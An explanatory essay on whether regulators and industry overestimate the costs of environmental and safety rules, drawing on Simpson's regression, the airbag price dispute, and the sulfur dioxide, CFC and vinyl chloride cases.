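Simpson's pairs of forecast and actual costs show how unreliable average ratios are. The average ratio of forecast to cost is 1.94, which suggests that agencies overestimate costs, but the average ratio of cost to forecast is 1.11, which suggests that they underestimate them. Each average depends heavily on one rule. In Simpson's data, the forecast for OSHA's lead standard was 11.2 times the cost, and without that standard the first average falls to 1.40. A British hygiene rule for butchers' shops cost five times its forecast, and without it the second average falls to 0.88.

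The forecasts add up to $19.3 billion and the actual costs to $16.5 billion, an overestimate of 17 percent. Simpson objects that adding up such different rules mixes "apples and oranges" and lets the most expensive ones dominate. The objection has some force here, because eight of the 18 pairs are parts of the Dutch environmental plan and make up 87 percent of the forecast total. A modest overall error can also hide agencies that err in opposite directions. The forecasts for five OSHA rules add up to about four times the actual cost, while those for three British rules add up to only 37 percent of the actual cost.

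### Simpson's regression

Simpson preferred to fit a straight line through the 18 pairs, predicting costs from forecasts. If forecasts are unbiased, each cost should equal its forecast plus an error that can't be predicted from the forecast, so the line should start at zero and rise by one dollar for every dollar of forecast. The working paper's introduction describes the regression as predicting forecasts from costs, but in the equation and the printed results it predicts costs from forecasts.

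In principle, it matters whether the line predicts costs from forecasts or forecasts from costs. In the four-rule example every forecast is $100 million, so a line predicting forecasts from costs would be flat, and an unbiased agency would fail the test. With Simpson's data the two orders give nearly the same slope, 0.95 and 0.94.

The fitted line had a slope of 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and an intercept of −0.092, apparently in billions of dollars, with a standard error of 0.132. Neither differs significantly from the slope of 1 and intercept of 0 expected of unbiased forecasts. Because expensive rules probably have larger errors, Simpson also weighted the pairs by the size of the forecast, and again could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

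With 18 cases, this is weak evidence. In the journal version, Simpson warns that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong reason to accept it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from roughly 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with no bias, but also with actual costs that rise by only 80 cents for each extra dollar of forecast cost.

The regression can't settle much, because its result also changes when a single rule is dropped. Without the Dutch plan, the other ten pairs give a slope of 0.48, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.92, which excludes one. Also leaving out OSHA's vinyl chloride standard, whose forecast was about four times its actual cost, brings the slope back to 0.94.

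### Which rules get studied

Simpson had so few pairs because most published comparisons lack usable figures for total cost. Only 7 of the 28 rules in Harrington and colleagues' survey had such figures, and only one of the seven came from EPA. Simpson could use three of MacLeod and colleagues' eight British rules, apparently the two underestimates and the one accurate forecast. If so, Simpson's test left out all five British overestimates.

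Researchers also choose which rules to study. Hahn and Tetlock, whom Morgenstern quotes, suspect that academics favor rules with some novel feature or a good chance of a publishable finding. That probably brings in too many badly wrong forecasts. Simpson raises the opposite possibility for the 18 pairs, that agencies analyzed these rules more carefully than most. That would explain why good figures exist, and it would make the forecasts better than usual.

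Incentive rules, which work through permits or fees, are overrepresented, as Harrington and colleagues feared, but this explains less of the pattern in total costs than one might expect. In their draft, forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 2. Leaving out the eight incentive rules still leaves 8 overestimates and 2 underestimates. For four of those eight overestimates, however, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed, as it did for coke ovens and lead. Setting those aside too leaves four overestimates, all for OSHA rules.

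Several surveys share cases, including OSHA's vinyl chloride standard, which appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Harrington and colleagues' survey and Simpson's regression. *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs* (Ackerman 2006) presents it as a classic example of overestimation.

Selection would also hide overestimates because, as Simpson points out, nobody can check the forecast for a rule that an agency never issued. Suppose two rules would each cost $100 million and bring benefits of $110 million, and the agency forecasts a cost of $80 million for one and $120 million for the other. Its forecasts are right on average, but it drops the second rule because the forecast cost exceeds the benefits, and the only forecast left to check is too low. Planners of public investment projects tend to select the components whose costs they have underestimated, according to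 Harrington and colleagues, who see no reason why a similar effect should not apply to regulation. If it does, agencies overestimate the cost of the rules they consider more than the surveys of issued rules suggest.

Morgenstern tried to reduce selection bias by studying whole classes of rules, such as all the technology standards for toxic air pollutants under one section of the Clean Air Act, but data problems made this infeasible. Eight of the nine studies eventually came from two competitions that judged research proposals partly on originality. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study when they adopt a rule, including what to measure and what data they will need. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, likewise argue that some effects are hard to measure unless agencies design the rule with evaluation in mind. Even with better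 data, the sample would not be representative unless agencies stopped choosing rules by how easy they are to study.

### Reasons to infer bias anyway

Ackerman, writing before Simpson, tested whether chance could explain Harrington and colleagues' count. He scored each forecast as +1 if it was too high, −1 if it was too low and 0 otherwise. The average was about 0.4. If one treats the rules as a random sample, a result that far from zero would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the test doesn't address skew, because an unbiased forecaster of skewed costs would also get a positive average score.

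The Office of Management and Budget's 40 cost forecasts, scored the same way, average 0.10 with a standard error of 0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. Ackerman dismisses the office's rules as a convenience sample, picked because data were available. Harrington and colleagues' sample was also picked because data were available.

Ackerman also argues that several known practices push forecasts upward. Citing a 2002 review by McGarity and Ruttenberg, he says that agencies depend on industry for data, make cautious assumptions in case of a lawsuit, and ignore the savings that come with experience and larger volumes. Agencies also sometimes count costs that existing rules already impose as costs of a new rule. The tendency to correct mainly estimates that are too low also pushes forecasts up. If these pressures are strong enough, forecasts will be biased no matter how skewed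 the costs are.

But McGarity and Ruttenberg also list pressures that push cost estimates down. Agencies tend to overlook indirect social costs, rely on equipment vendors who want to win new markets, and allow too little for things going wrong. Ackerman judges the upward pressures more numerous and more powerful. Their relative strength is harder to check than their number, and Fraas and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed could not test explanations based on agencies' motives or on one-sided correction of errors.

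Later evidence on EPA's rules has not settled the question either. Fraas and colleagues examined 13 rules and concluded that they could not say whether EPA's rules generally cost more or less than it forecasts. They could judge the forecast of total cost for only 3 of the rules, and had incomplete data even for those. The forecast was probably too high for a rule on pulp and paper mills, where capital costs were 55 percent lower than expected, and for a rule on car paint. It was about right for the first years of sulfur dioxide trading, which EPA expected to cost $700 million to $1.5 billion a year and later estimates put at $700 million to $900 million. Forecasts of unit cost were probably too high for four rules and too low for at least two, though in several cases this was true for only some of the affected firms.

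## Industry cost forecasts and the dispute over airbag prices

Most surveys of cost forecasts cover regulators' figures. Fewer researchers have checked the forecasts of regulated firms, and most of those forecasts were too high. Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett's 1980 survey allows a direct comparison between industry and EPA. According to Simpson, industry overestimated capital spending for four of the five EPA rules, and EPA overestimated it for three. Harrington and colleagues left industry's forecasts out of their comparison but remarked that bias in them is perhaps to be expected.

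### Why a firm's forecast may be too high

A firm that will have to pay for a rule usually gains if the regulator weakens, delays or drops it, and a high cost forecast is an argument for doing so. The regulator usually knows less about costs than the firm and often can't check the forecast. In 1992 GAO found that carmakers kept their current costs and production plans confidential. EPA and the car safety regulator, NHTSA, based some of their own estimates on 1970s component prices adjusted for inflation.

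A firm may also overestimate costs in good faith because it has not yet looked for savings. If it does expect a saving, it may not disclose it. The economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges pointed out in a 1997 article for The American Prospect that much of the information about possible innovations consists of trade secrets, which firms have little incentive to reveal.

Goodstein and Hodges describe a 1990 forecast by the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. Congress was considering stricter limits on air pollution, and Hahn and his co-author predicted that at least 20,000 people would lose their jobs directly, mostly because steel companies would close their coke ovens. They acknowledged that better technology could reduce the losses, but left it out because it was hard to predict. They cited an industry source for the claim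 that the ovens would have to close.

Congress then passed limits on toxic emissions that were in most respects stricter than those Hahn had assumed. Over almost seven years, fewer than 7,000 workers received the retraining aid that the law offered to people it put out of work, and none of them came from closed coke plants. Aid claims are an imperfect count of lost jobs, but output in the coke and blast furnace industries rose between 1992 and 1995, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of closures.

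A 1974 law gives carmakers a reason not to argue too openly about cost, because a manufacturer that wants to block a safety standard on cost grounds has to publish full cost information, except for trade secrets. GAO found that no manufacturer had tried this since at least 1980. Industry officials told GAO that they disliked arguing about cost when the other side was talking about lives saved, and preferred to dispute deadlines and technical details. They seldom commented on cost unless a rule was far-reaching and controversial. The industry forecasts that researchers can check therefore come mostly from rules that industry fought hard, and may be less accurate than its forecasts for ordinary rules would have been.

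Some firms have a reason to forecast too low. A firm may support a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the firm itself, and it will then want the rule to look cheap. Harrington and colleagues cite Salop and Scheffman (1983) for the idea that firms seek regulation to raise their rivals' costs, and suggest the chemical company du Pont as a possible example. Du Pont held patents on several promising substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and cleaning agents that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the phase-out of CFCs as a chance to gain market share. Even so, a 1997 study by Hammitt found that early forecasts of the cost of the phase-out were too high.

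Depending on the type of rule, firms may also have an incentive to understate costs. If a regulator plans to charge a fee for each ton of pollution and to base it on the cleanup costs that firms report, firms do better to report low costs. The regulator will then think a low fee is enough, and firms will pay less for every ton they still emit. If the regulator instead plans to issue a limited number of permits, firms do better to report high costs, because the regulator may then issue more permits. Kwerel (1977) analyzed both cases and showed that a suitable combination of fees and permits removes the incentive to misreport.

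### Checks on industry's forecasts

In *Falling Prices*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Hodges (1997) compared forecasts with later costs for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. In their article, Goodstein and Hodges identify who made most of the forecasts, and they attribute only the first two of the ten listed below to industry. Simpson, by contrast, describes them as mainly industry's forecasts, which would make the result unsurprising.

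| Subject | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene emissions | Chemical industry | $350,000 per plant | Almost nothing |
| CFCs in car air conditioners | Carmakers | $650–$1,200 per car | $40–$400 per car |
| Asbestos in workplaces | OSHA's consultant | More than double the later figure | – |
| Coke ovens (OSHA, 1976) | OSHA's consultant | $200 million to over $1 billion | $160 million |
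| Cotton dust | OSHA's consultant | $700 million a year | $205 million, then $83 million |
| Vinyl chloride | OSHA's consultant | $109 million a year | $20 million a year |
| Coke ovens (EPA, 1987) | EPA | $4 billion | $250–$400 million |
| CFC production | EPA | $3.55 per kilogram | $2.45 per kilogram |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | A United Nations committee | Members disagreed on whether a phase-out was possible | Committee judged it feasible |
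| Strip mining | Not stated | $6–$12 per ton of coal | $0.50–$1 per ton |

Both industry forecasts on the list were far off. Even the lowest forecast for car air conditioners was above the highest later estimate. But two cases are very few, and most of the other forecasts on the list came from regulators and their consultants. EPA's later figures for coke ovens and CFC production are also revised forecasts, not actual costs. The first cotton dust forecast was for a stricter limit than the one OSHA adopted.

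The president of Firestone's plastics division said that a vinyl chloride limit of one part per million put the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". OSHA's consultant thought this limit unattainable and forecast that a looser one would cost $109 million a year. OSHA adopted the strict limit anyway. Firms met it for about $20 million a year, and the price of polyvinyl chloride rose by about 6 percent.

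In *Determining the costs to industry of environmental regulation*, the European researchers Haq, Bailey and colleagues examined the arguments and cost estimates that industry had presented during negotiations over European and international environmental rules. In *Mind the gap!*, Bailey, Haq and Gouldson (2002) then compared estimates of this kind with later costs. Simpson reports that industry's estimates were consistently too high. Firms have the most to gain from a high figure during negotiations, so these estimates may be less accurate than those they use for their own planning.

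Industry usually forecasts higher costs than regulators do, but its forecasts are sometimes more accurate. In 1982 NHTSA forecast that a third brake light, mounted high at the back of a car, would cost $4.13 to $7.07, while industry forecast $8 to $17. NHTSA later found that the average cost was about $9, above its own range and near the bottom of industry's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a figure of $27, higher than either forecast, but GAO notes that the bureau gets such figures directly from industry and does no analysis of its own. Estimates made after a rule takes effect can therefore depend on industry's figures as much as forecasts can.

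### From the first proposals to an airbag in every new car

Carmakers, regulators and insurers argued about the cost of airbags for two decades and left an unusually full record of their forecasts. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) collected these forecasts for California's air pollution regulator, which wanted to know how carmakers might respond to limits on greenhouse gases. The dispute began with proposals to require passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to fasten anything.

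| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Ford asks to be allowed to fit ignition interlocks instead of airbags. An interlock prevents a car from starting until the seat belt is fastened. |
| 1972 | A federal appeals court rules that NHTSA may require safety technology that is not yet fully developed. |
| 1974 | Interlocks appear in new cars. Many drivers disconnect them, and the House of Representatives votes to void the requirement. |
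| 1974–76 | General Motors (GM) offers airbags as an option and sells just over 10,000 cars with them. |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds that the Transportation Department acted arbitrarily when it rescinded a passive-restraint standard. |
| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new rule, which covers 10 percent of 1987 models and rises to all 1990 models. |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags for the driver and front passenger. |
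| 1997–98 | The requirement reaches all new cars in September 1997 and all new light trucks a year later. |

The 1984 rule set a level of protection and let carmakers choose how to reach it. They could install airbags or automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant without being fastened and cost much less. Dole thought airbags might protect people better if they also wore belts, but that automatic belts were probably more cost-effective. She also feared that requiring airbags would provoke a public backlash and discourage the invention of other devices. To encourage airbags, the rule gave carmakers 50 percent extra credit for each car that had one. Dole predicted that competition, fear of lawsuits and pride in their products would stop carmakers from simply choosing the cheapest device. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the US population had passed seat belt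 laws by April 1989.

Most carmakers did choose the cheaper device at first. Of about 10 million 1988-model cars sold in the United States, only about 220,000 had a driver's airbag, and European luxury brands made more than half of those. But many drivers disliked automatic belts, and buyers began to care more about safety. The three big Detroit carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Abeles and colleagues think the widespread use of airbags was almost a foregone conclusion by the time Congress required them.

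### How much depended on volume

Abeles and colleagues list dozens of forecasts from 1976 to 1982 of what an airbag would cost a car buyer. In 1982 dollars, the auto industry's forecasts range from $193 to $1,144 and average $579, while those of regulators, insurers and others outside the industry average $266. These averages combine forecasts for very different numbers of cars, and they weight every forecast equally, although 15 of the 21 industry figures come from Ford or GM.

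Much of this range depends on how many airbags the forecaster assumed carmakers would install. The table shows some of the forecasts that state a volume.

| Forecaster | Cars with airbags | Price to the buyer (1982 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | 200,000 | $828 |
| Ford | 787,000 | $575 |
| Ford | Nearly all | $235 |
| GM | 400,000 | $581 |
| GM | 750,000 | $509 |
| GM | Nearly all | $193 |
| NHTSA | Nearly all | $112 |
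| Automobile Occupant Protection Association | 100,000 | $500 |
| Automobile Occupant Protection Association | 1,000,000 | $240 |

(Elsewhere, Abeles and colleagues give GM's $581 and $509 as 1979 dollars. If that is correct, both figures should be about a third higher in this table.)

A carmaker has to design and test an airbag system and buy the tools to make it, whether it sells a thousand cars or a million. With more cars, each buyer pays a smaller share of these fixed costs. But this alone can't explain the drop in Ford's forecast from $575 to $235 unless nearly all of the cost was fixed. Ford probably also assumed that components would be cheaper if suppliers were making them for almost every new car.

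When Ford and GM assumed nearly full installation, their forecasts were below the $266 average of regulators, insurers and others, and close to the $220 that NHTSA forecast in 1984. Ford's figure was still about twice NHTSA's under the same assumption. But most of the gap between the two averages came from different assumptions about how many cars would have airbags, rather than from the cost of a mass-produced airbag.

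Carmakers could assume low volumes because automatic belts would also satisfy the rule. In 1982 Ford sold about 1.35 million cars in the United States and GM about 3.5 million. Ford thus based its forecast of $828 on putting airbags in about 15 percent of its cars, and GM based its forecast of $581 on about 11 percent. Abeles and colleagues describe the reasoning as circular. If airbags were expensive, carmakers would install belts in most cars, and airbags would then be expensive because carmakers installed so few. If the rule had required airbags in every car, carmakers could not have based their forecasts on low volumes.

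The low-volume assumption was realistic for the first few years. Ford sold only 13,471 cars of the 1988 model year with airbags. It had offered the airbag by itself for as much as $815, and admitted that it was losing money at that price. But the assumption was badly wrong as a forecast of what airbags would cost if every car had to have one.

Carmakers and NHTSA also disagreed about production volumes. GAO found that NHTSA assumed production runs of at least 300,000 cars, while industry officials said most of their product lines were smaller. NHTSA replied that only a few suppliers made the parts, so a supplier could produce in large volume even if each car model sold in small numbers. This argument was reasonable for the airbag itself, but carmakers also had to redesign each model to fit it.

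### The markup from factory to showroom

The carmakers' markups for overhead and profit also raised their forecasts. In July 1979 a Transportation Department official criticized these forecasts in an internal memo with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs". The memo contained confidential cost figures, and the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, released it to the press.

Ford expected each system to cost it $300 if it made 200,000, and to sell for $825, a markup of 2.8. (The memo's $825 and the $828 above are apparently the same forecast.) GM expected a cost of $221 and a price of $581 at 400,000 cars, a markup of 2.6. NHTSA normally multiplies manufacturing cost by 1.33 and then by 1.51, a total markup of about 2, which would have made Ford's price about $600. Ford's higher markup therefore added more than $200 to its forecast, but even at $600 the price would have been more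 than double Ford's forecast for nearly full installation.

The carmakers did not explain how they calculated their markups. A higher markup at low volume could be legitimate if it included development and tooling costs, which a small production run spreads over fewer cars. GM's figures partly fit this explanation, because its markup was 2.1 in a forecast for 3.5 million cars and 2.6 in forecasts for 400,000 and 750,000. But the markup was the same at the two smaller volumes, although fixed costs per car should have been much lower at 750,000 cars than at 400,000.

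Ford's forecasts also rose quickly. In August 1978 it forecast a price of $268 at a volume of 885,000 cars, and in July 1979 a price of $575 at a volume of 787,000. The first figure is in 1976 dollars and the second in 1982 dollars, so inflation explains much of the increase, though probably not all of it.

John DeLorean, a former GM executive turned consultant, accused GM of using an unusual costing method because it opposed the regulation. He forecast $135 to $167 in 1982 dollars, using what he described as GM's normal method. He also argued that GM could have sold its optional airbags of the mid-1970s for about $100 rather than the $225 to $315 it charged. GM lost money on them even at the higher price. It had tooled up to make more than 100,000 cars with airbags and sold about a tenth of that, so a $100 price would have required far more buyers than GM found.

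### Whose forecast was closer

Abeles and colleagues conclude that carmakers tended to overestimate costs, sometimes intentionally, by assuming small production runs and unusual schedules for recovering their investment. They also write in their summary that government and advocacy groups often underestimated costs, but in the body of the study they call NHTSA's forecasts reasonably accurate and say later experience supported them.

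These statements are compatible if the forecasts that were too low came mainly from outside NHTSA. The Transportation Department and the insurer Allstate, for example, published forecasts of about $150 in 1982 dollars, well below NHTSA's later figure of $220. But NHTSA's own forecast of $112 for nearly full installation was even lower, so not every figure from the agency was reasonably accurate. Abeles and colleagues add that NHTSA was more overoptimistic about how many lives airbags would save than about how much they would cost.

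They are also fairly lenient towards the carmakers, whose forecasts they consider reasonably accurate given the assumptions behind them. Ford's $828 may well have been a sound estimate for 200,000 cars, but it was a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to require airbags in all cars. Readers who saw only the price could not have known how much it depended on the number of cars produced.

GAO tried to settle the question in 1992 but could not. By then most carmakers included a driver's airbag in the base price, and the few that still sold it as an option charged between $224 and $800. That range was too wide to settle the dispute, since NHTSA's figure of $220 was just below it and industry's $500 was within it. Option prices are also a poor measure of cost, because GM and Ford had sold their early airbags at a loss, while carmakers could later charge well above cost because buyers wanted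 them. The Office of Management and Budget later judged NHTSA's forecast accurate.

### How the cost argument contributed to delay

Abeles and colleagues describe cost as one of the most successful arguments against an airbag rule. Carmakers could make this argument at congressional hearings and in the press, where the large sums in the low-volume forecasts made airbags look unaffordable for ordinary buyers. They did not need to challenge the rule formally on cost, which would have required them to publish their figures.

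Airbags faced obstacles besides cost. Many people doubted that an airbag could sit unused for years and then reliably inflate within milliseconds. Carmakers feared lawsuits if one failed or went off by accident. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) has a section on airbag issues that covers small cars, product liability and sodium azide, the toxic chemical that generated the gas. Because of these other obstacles, it is impossible to say how much earlier the rule would have come if everyone had agreed on the price.

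Cheaper alternatives strengthened the cost argument. Carmakers could propose interlocks, automatic belts or seat belt laws, and each proposal gave officials a reason to wait. The industry was less able to delay emissions rules, because Congress had written strict deadlines into the law and a carmaker could get at most about a year's relief, and only if it could show that it had tried and failed to comply. Abeles and colleagues write that once NHTSA had granted one long delay on passive restraints, it found the rule even harder to enact.

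Regulatory delay also helped keep the price high. GM invested in making airbags in the 1970s, but regulators did not adopt a standard that would have guaranteed a market. Abeles and colleagues believe the lack of a standard contributed significantly to the collapse of GM's program, though they also blame GM for weak marketing and giving up quickly. Because airbags were not being made on a large scale, carmakers could keep citing low-volume prices.

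In an independent analysis, the economist William Nordhaus, who had tended to favor less regulation, concluded that rescinding the passive-restraint standard would harm the economy. According to Abeles and colleagues, both sides respected his analysis and found it hard to refute.

Abeles and colleagues argue that if regulators had required airbags from the start, both forecast and actual costs would have been lower, because carmakers would have produced more airbags and concentrated their research on them. This is easier to see in hindsight, since nobody knew in the early 1970s that drivers would reject interlocks and automatic belts. A rule that leaves the design open also often lets firms find a cheaper solution, and Abeles and colleagues themselves recommend broad performance standards for greenhouse gases, where carmakers have many technologies to choose from.

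The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst describe a longer-lasting effect of such disputes in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). NHTSA's early rules required technology that carmakers had not planned to develop, and the industry resisted fiercely. After court defeats and political opposition, the agency largely stopped issuing such rules. When it returned to rulemaking, it mostly required devices that many new cars already had. This avoided fights with the industry, but some of those devices might have spread to nearly all cars without a rule.

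Mashaw and Harfst think deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may well have led to more deaths. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 people by August 2003, but this total doesn't show how many more people an earlier rule would have saved. Airbags from the 1970s would have been less advanced, and even those of the 1990s killed some children and small women in low-speed crashes.

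## Cheaper ways to comply that forecasters did not foresee

Carmakers' forecasts for airbags were high mostly because they assumed small production runs. Under other rules, forecasts were too high because firms found ways to comply that the forecasts had not included. In the 1970s, US officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle and expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Harrington and colleagues report that once the limit was official, farmers found ways around the problem and destroyed three cows.

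According to Simpson, the most widely accepted explanation for high forecasts is that regulators pay too little attention to this kind of innovation. This explanation fits some well-known cases better than others, and it is often unclear whether the rule caused the innovation.

### Why forecasters price a known method

Agencies base their cost estimates on existing technology, partly because they may have to prove in court that firms can comply with the rule. They would have little evidence to support a prediction that firms will invent something cheaper, and judges examine the evidence closely. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a 1992 case in which a federal appeals court reviewed OSHA's limits on some 425 workplace chemicals and found the agency's evidence insufficient, partly because it covered only broad groups of industries. In 1994 the same court sent back part of a cadmium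 rule because the evidence did not adequately represent one industry out of nearly 100.

A high forecast does no harm for this purpose, as long as firms could afford the rule even at the forecast cost. The Office of Technology Assessment studied eight OSHA rules and found that the agency had correctly judged compliance to be technically possible for seven of them. These included the cotton dust and formaldehyde rules, whose costs OSHA had greatly overestimated.

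Even an agency with no fear of lawsuits would find it hard to include innovation in its cost forecasts. Harrington and colleagues think experience justifies some confidence that compliance costs will fall, but not a prediction of how fast. Sometimes the expected technology never arrives, as with the new lead smelting processes that OSHA had counted on in 1978.

Ignoring likely improvements can also lead an agency to set too weak a standard. In 1984 OSHA limited hospital workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, to one part per million. Government health researchers had recommended a limit ten times stricter, and OSHA acknowledged that its limit left a significant risk. But the instruments available then could not reliably measure much lower concentrations. Better instruments existed by 1986 or 1987, and the Office of Technology Assessment found little sign that OSHA had considered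 whether they might soon appear.

### Sulfur dioxide: a fifteenfold error that was closer to twofold

In 1990 Congress capped the sulfur dioxide that US power plants emit, mainly to reduce acid rain. The cap is 8.95 million tons a year, about half of 1980 emissions. Each plant receives permits and must hold one for every ton it emits. Its owner can sell spare permits or save them for later years. The limits applied to the 110 dirtiest plants from 1995 and to nearly all plants that burn fossil fuels from 2000.

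Industry at first forecast costs as high as $1,500 a ton of sulfur dioxide. Permits sold for about $100 in 1997 and about $150 by early 1999. Carol Browner, the head of EPA, contrasted the forecast with the 1997 price in a speech that year, and others used such figures to argue that forecasts of environmental costs deserve little attention. Smith, Platt and Ellerman objected in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (1998) that these comparisons greatly overstate the error.

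The $1,500 figure was a high-end estimate from the industry. A 1990 study for EPA, which matched the final law more closely, forecast $579 to $760 a ton in 1995 dollars. Forecasts also depended on how freely firms would trade. Another 1990 study predicted $742 to $1,032 a ton if trading worked perfectly and $1,935 if it did not.

The forecasts and the permit prices also referred to different years. EPA's figure was for about 2010, when the stricter second phase would be fully in effect. Because firms can save permits, today's price should be roughly the expected future price, discounted to the present. If permits were much cheaper than that, firms would buy them to use later. *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw 1998) uses a discount rate of 8 percent a year. At that rate, $579 to $760 in 2010 corresponds to about $213 to $279 in 1997 (dividing by 1.08 thirteen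 times). Harrington and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Burtraw, in which the forecast was $250, about twice the later price of about $125.

A permit price also shows only the marginal cost, which is the cost of removing the last ton. This is normally higher than the average cost per ton, but in 1995 it was lower. Permits sold for about $90, while two studies that Burtraw compares found average costs of $210 and $291 a ton, including the cost of scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from a plant's exhaust. Many firms had planned to comply without relying on the permit market, and some had built scrubbers, so the low permit price did not reduce what they had already spent. Total spending in the first phase could therefore be about what EPA had forecast even though permits were cheap. Smith and colleagues conclude that actual costs were near the low end of the initial range of forecasts.

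### What made sulfur dioxide cheaper to remove

Power companies could install scrubbers or burn coal with less sulfur, and both options improved. Forecasters had assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulfur dioxide and work about 85 percent of the time. Harrington and colleagues report that typical scrubbers removed about 95 percent and worked more than 95 percent of the time. Engineers had believed that older boilers could burn a mixture with no more than about 5 percent low-sulfur coal. After experiments and small modifications, some plants could raise the share to 40 percent.

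Low-sulfur coal also became cheaper, mainly because railroads charged less to carry it. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) used records of more than 800 generating units from 1985 to 1994 to estimate how the cost of switching coal depended on fuel prices, technology and emissions. For a typical plant from the first phase, the marginal cost at a given level of emissions fell by about $250 a ton between 1985 and 1995. By changing one factor at a time, the paper attributed about $200 of this to lower fuel prices and about $50 to better technology. These figures exclude scrubbers, but the paper also found that the cost of scrubbing had fallen by half.

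They used the same model to project the program's cost in 2010. The table compares their results with EPA's 1990 forecast, all in 1995 dollars.

| Assumptions | Marginal cost per ton | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's forecast | $579–$760 | $2.3–$5.9 billion |
| Carlson and colleagues, 1989 prices and technology | $560 | $1.90 billion |
| Carlson and colleagues, 1995 prices and technology | $436 | $1.51 billion |
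| Carlson and colleagues, 1995 prices, technology improving until 2010 | $291 | $1.04 billion |

With 1989 prices and technology, the model gives a marginal cost just below the low end of EPA's range. So EPA's forecast was a reasonable estimate of what the cap would have cost at the margin if prices and technology had stayed the same. Its forecast of total cost was further off, partly because it left out the two million tons of reductions that would have happened without the limits. The last row is also a forecast, and assumes that technology would keep improving as fast as it had between 1985 and 1994.

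The rule probably did not cause most of this saving. Railroad deregulation was unrelated to acid rain, and plants near cheap low-sulfur coal would have bought it anyway. In the model's preferred projection, 57 percent of the reductions at plants that switch coal cost nothing, because the cleaner coal is also cheaper. The technical improvements that Carlson and colleagues measured also came before any plant had to comply.

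But the rule may have contributed to the lower prices. Burtraw points out that coal mines, railroads and scrubber manufacturers had largely served separate markets, and that the permit program made them compete for the same customers. A 1986 industry study had predicted that higher demand would make low-sulfur coal more expensive, but the price fell as use expanded. In their main estimates, Carlson and colleagues assume that the program did not cause the fall in costs, and they acknowledge that this may understate its savings.

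### CFCs: substitutes that nobody yet produced

The cheaper methods are easier to connect to the rule in the case of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, Hammitt (2000) compared two forecasts with later market prices. As the government issued fewer permits for CFCs, their price rose, which showed the marginal cost of using fewer CFCs.

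The research organization RAND published the earlier forecast in May 1986, sixteen months before governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. The forecast was much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, but slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. RAND had not expected that HFC-134a could replace CFC-12 in refrigeration, and nobody had a commercial process for making it in 1986. From 1991, most new car air conditioners in the United States contained HFC-134a. Two other new compounds replaced CFC-11 in important types of foam.

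Users of CFC-113 relied less on new compounds and instead switched to other solvents and blends or changed their production processes to use less solvent. RAND's forecast was nearly right where firms depended least on new chemicals, as one would expect if innovation explains the other errors.

EPA published the later forecast in August 1988, after firms had searched intensively for substitutes for two years. This forecast was too low. Hammitt attributes part of the error to amendments to the Protocol that sped up the phase-out, so that firms had to stop using CFCs before some of the cheaper substitutes were ready. CFCs are therefore an example of overestimated costs only if one uses the 1986 forecast, as Harrington and colleagues do because it had more influence on the US decision to sign the Protocol.

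### Vinyl chloride: one new process and many familiar ones

In October 1974 OSHA cut the limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, from 500 parts per million to one, averaged over a shift. *Appendices to Preliminary Report* (1974), by OSHA's consulting firm Foster D. Snell, is dated August 23, six weeks before OSHA issued the rule.

For the limit that OSHA adopted, the consultant forecast a total cost of about $1 billion, including new equipment, lost production capacity and operating expenses. That was about four times the $228 million to $278 million that firms spent. The consultant's forecast of $109 million a year was for a looser limit, so it is not comparable with the $20 million a year that firms later spent.

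It is debatable whether OSHA made this error. The agency published no cost estimate of its own, and the consultant and the industry submitted their figures after the public hearings, when few outsiders could check them. OSHA did not accept their view. It did allow firms up to seven years to comply, however, and they needed only about 18 months.

The main surprise was stripping, a process that removes vinyl chloride left in PVC after manufacturing, which can otherwise escape later. A company brought it to market within a year of the rule. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, stripping also improved PVC production, and companies that developed new production methods after the rule earned money by licensing them.

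However, OSHA had anticipated most of the measures that firms took, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation, redesigning reactors and automating work that had exposed people to the gas. So the forecast was probably too high for familiar methods as well. Nobody seems to have calculated how much of the difference was due to stripping.

### Freedom to choose a method

Permits and fees let firms choose how to comply. Regulators overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used them in the draft by Harrington and colleagues, though the sample may overrepresent successes. The eighth rule, which reduced lead in gasoline, may also have cost less than forecast, since refiners phased out lead faster than EPA expected, but a collapse in world oil prices makes this hard to check.

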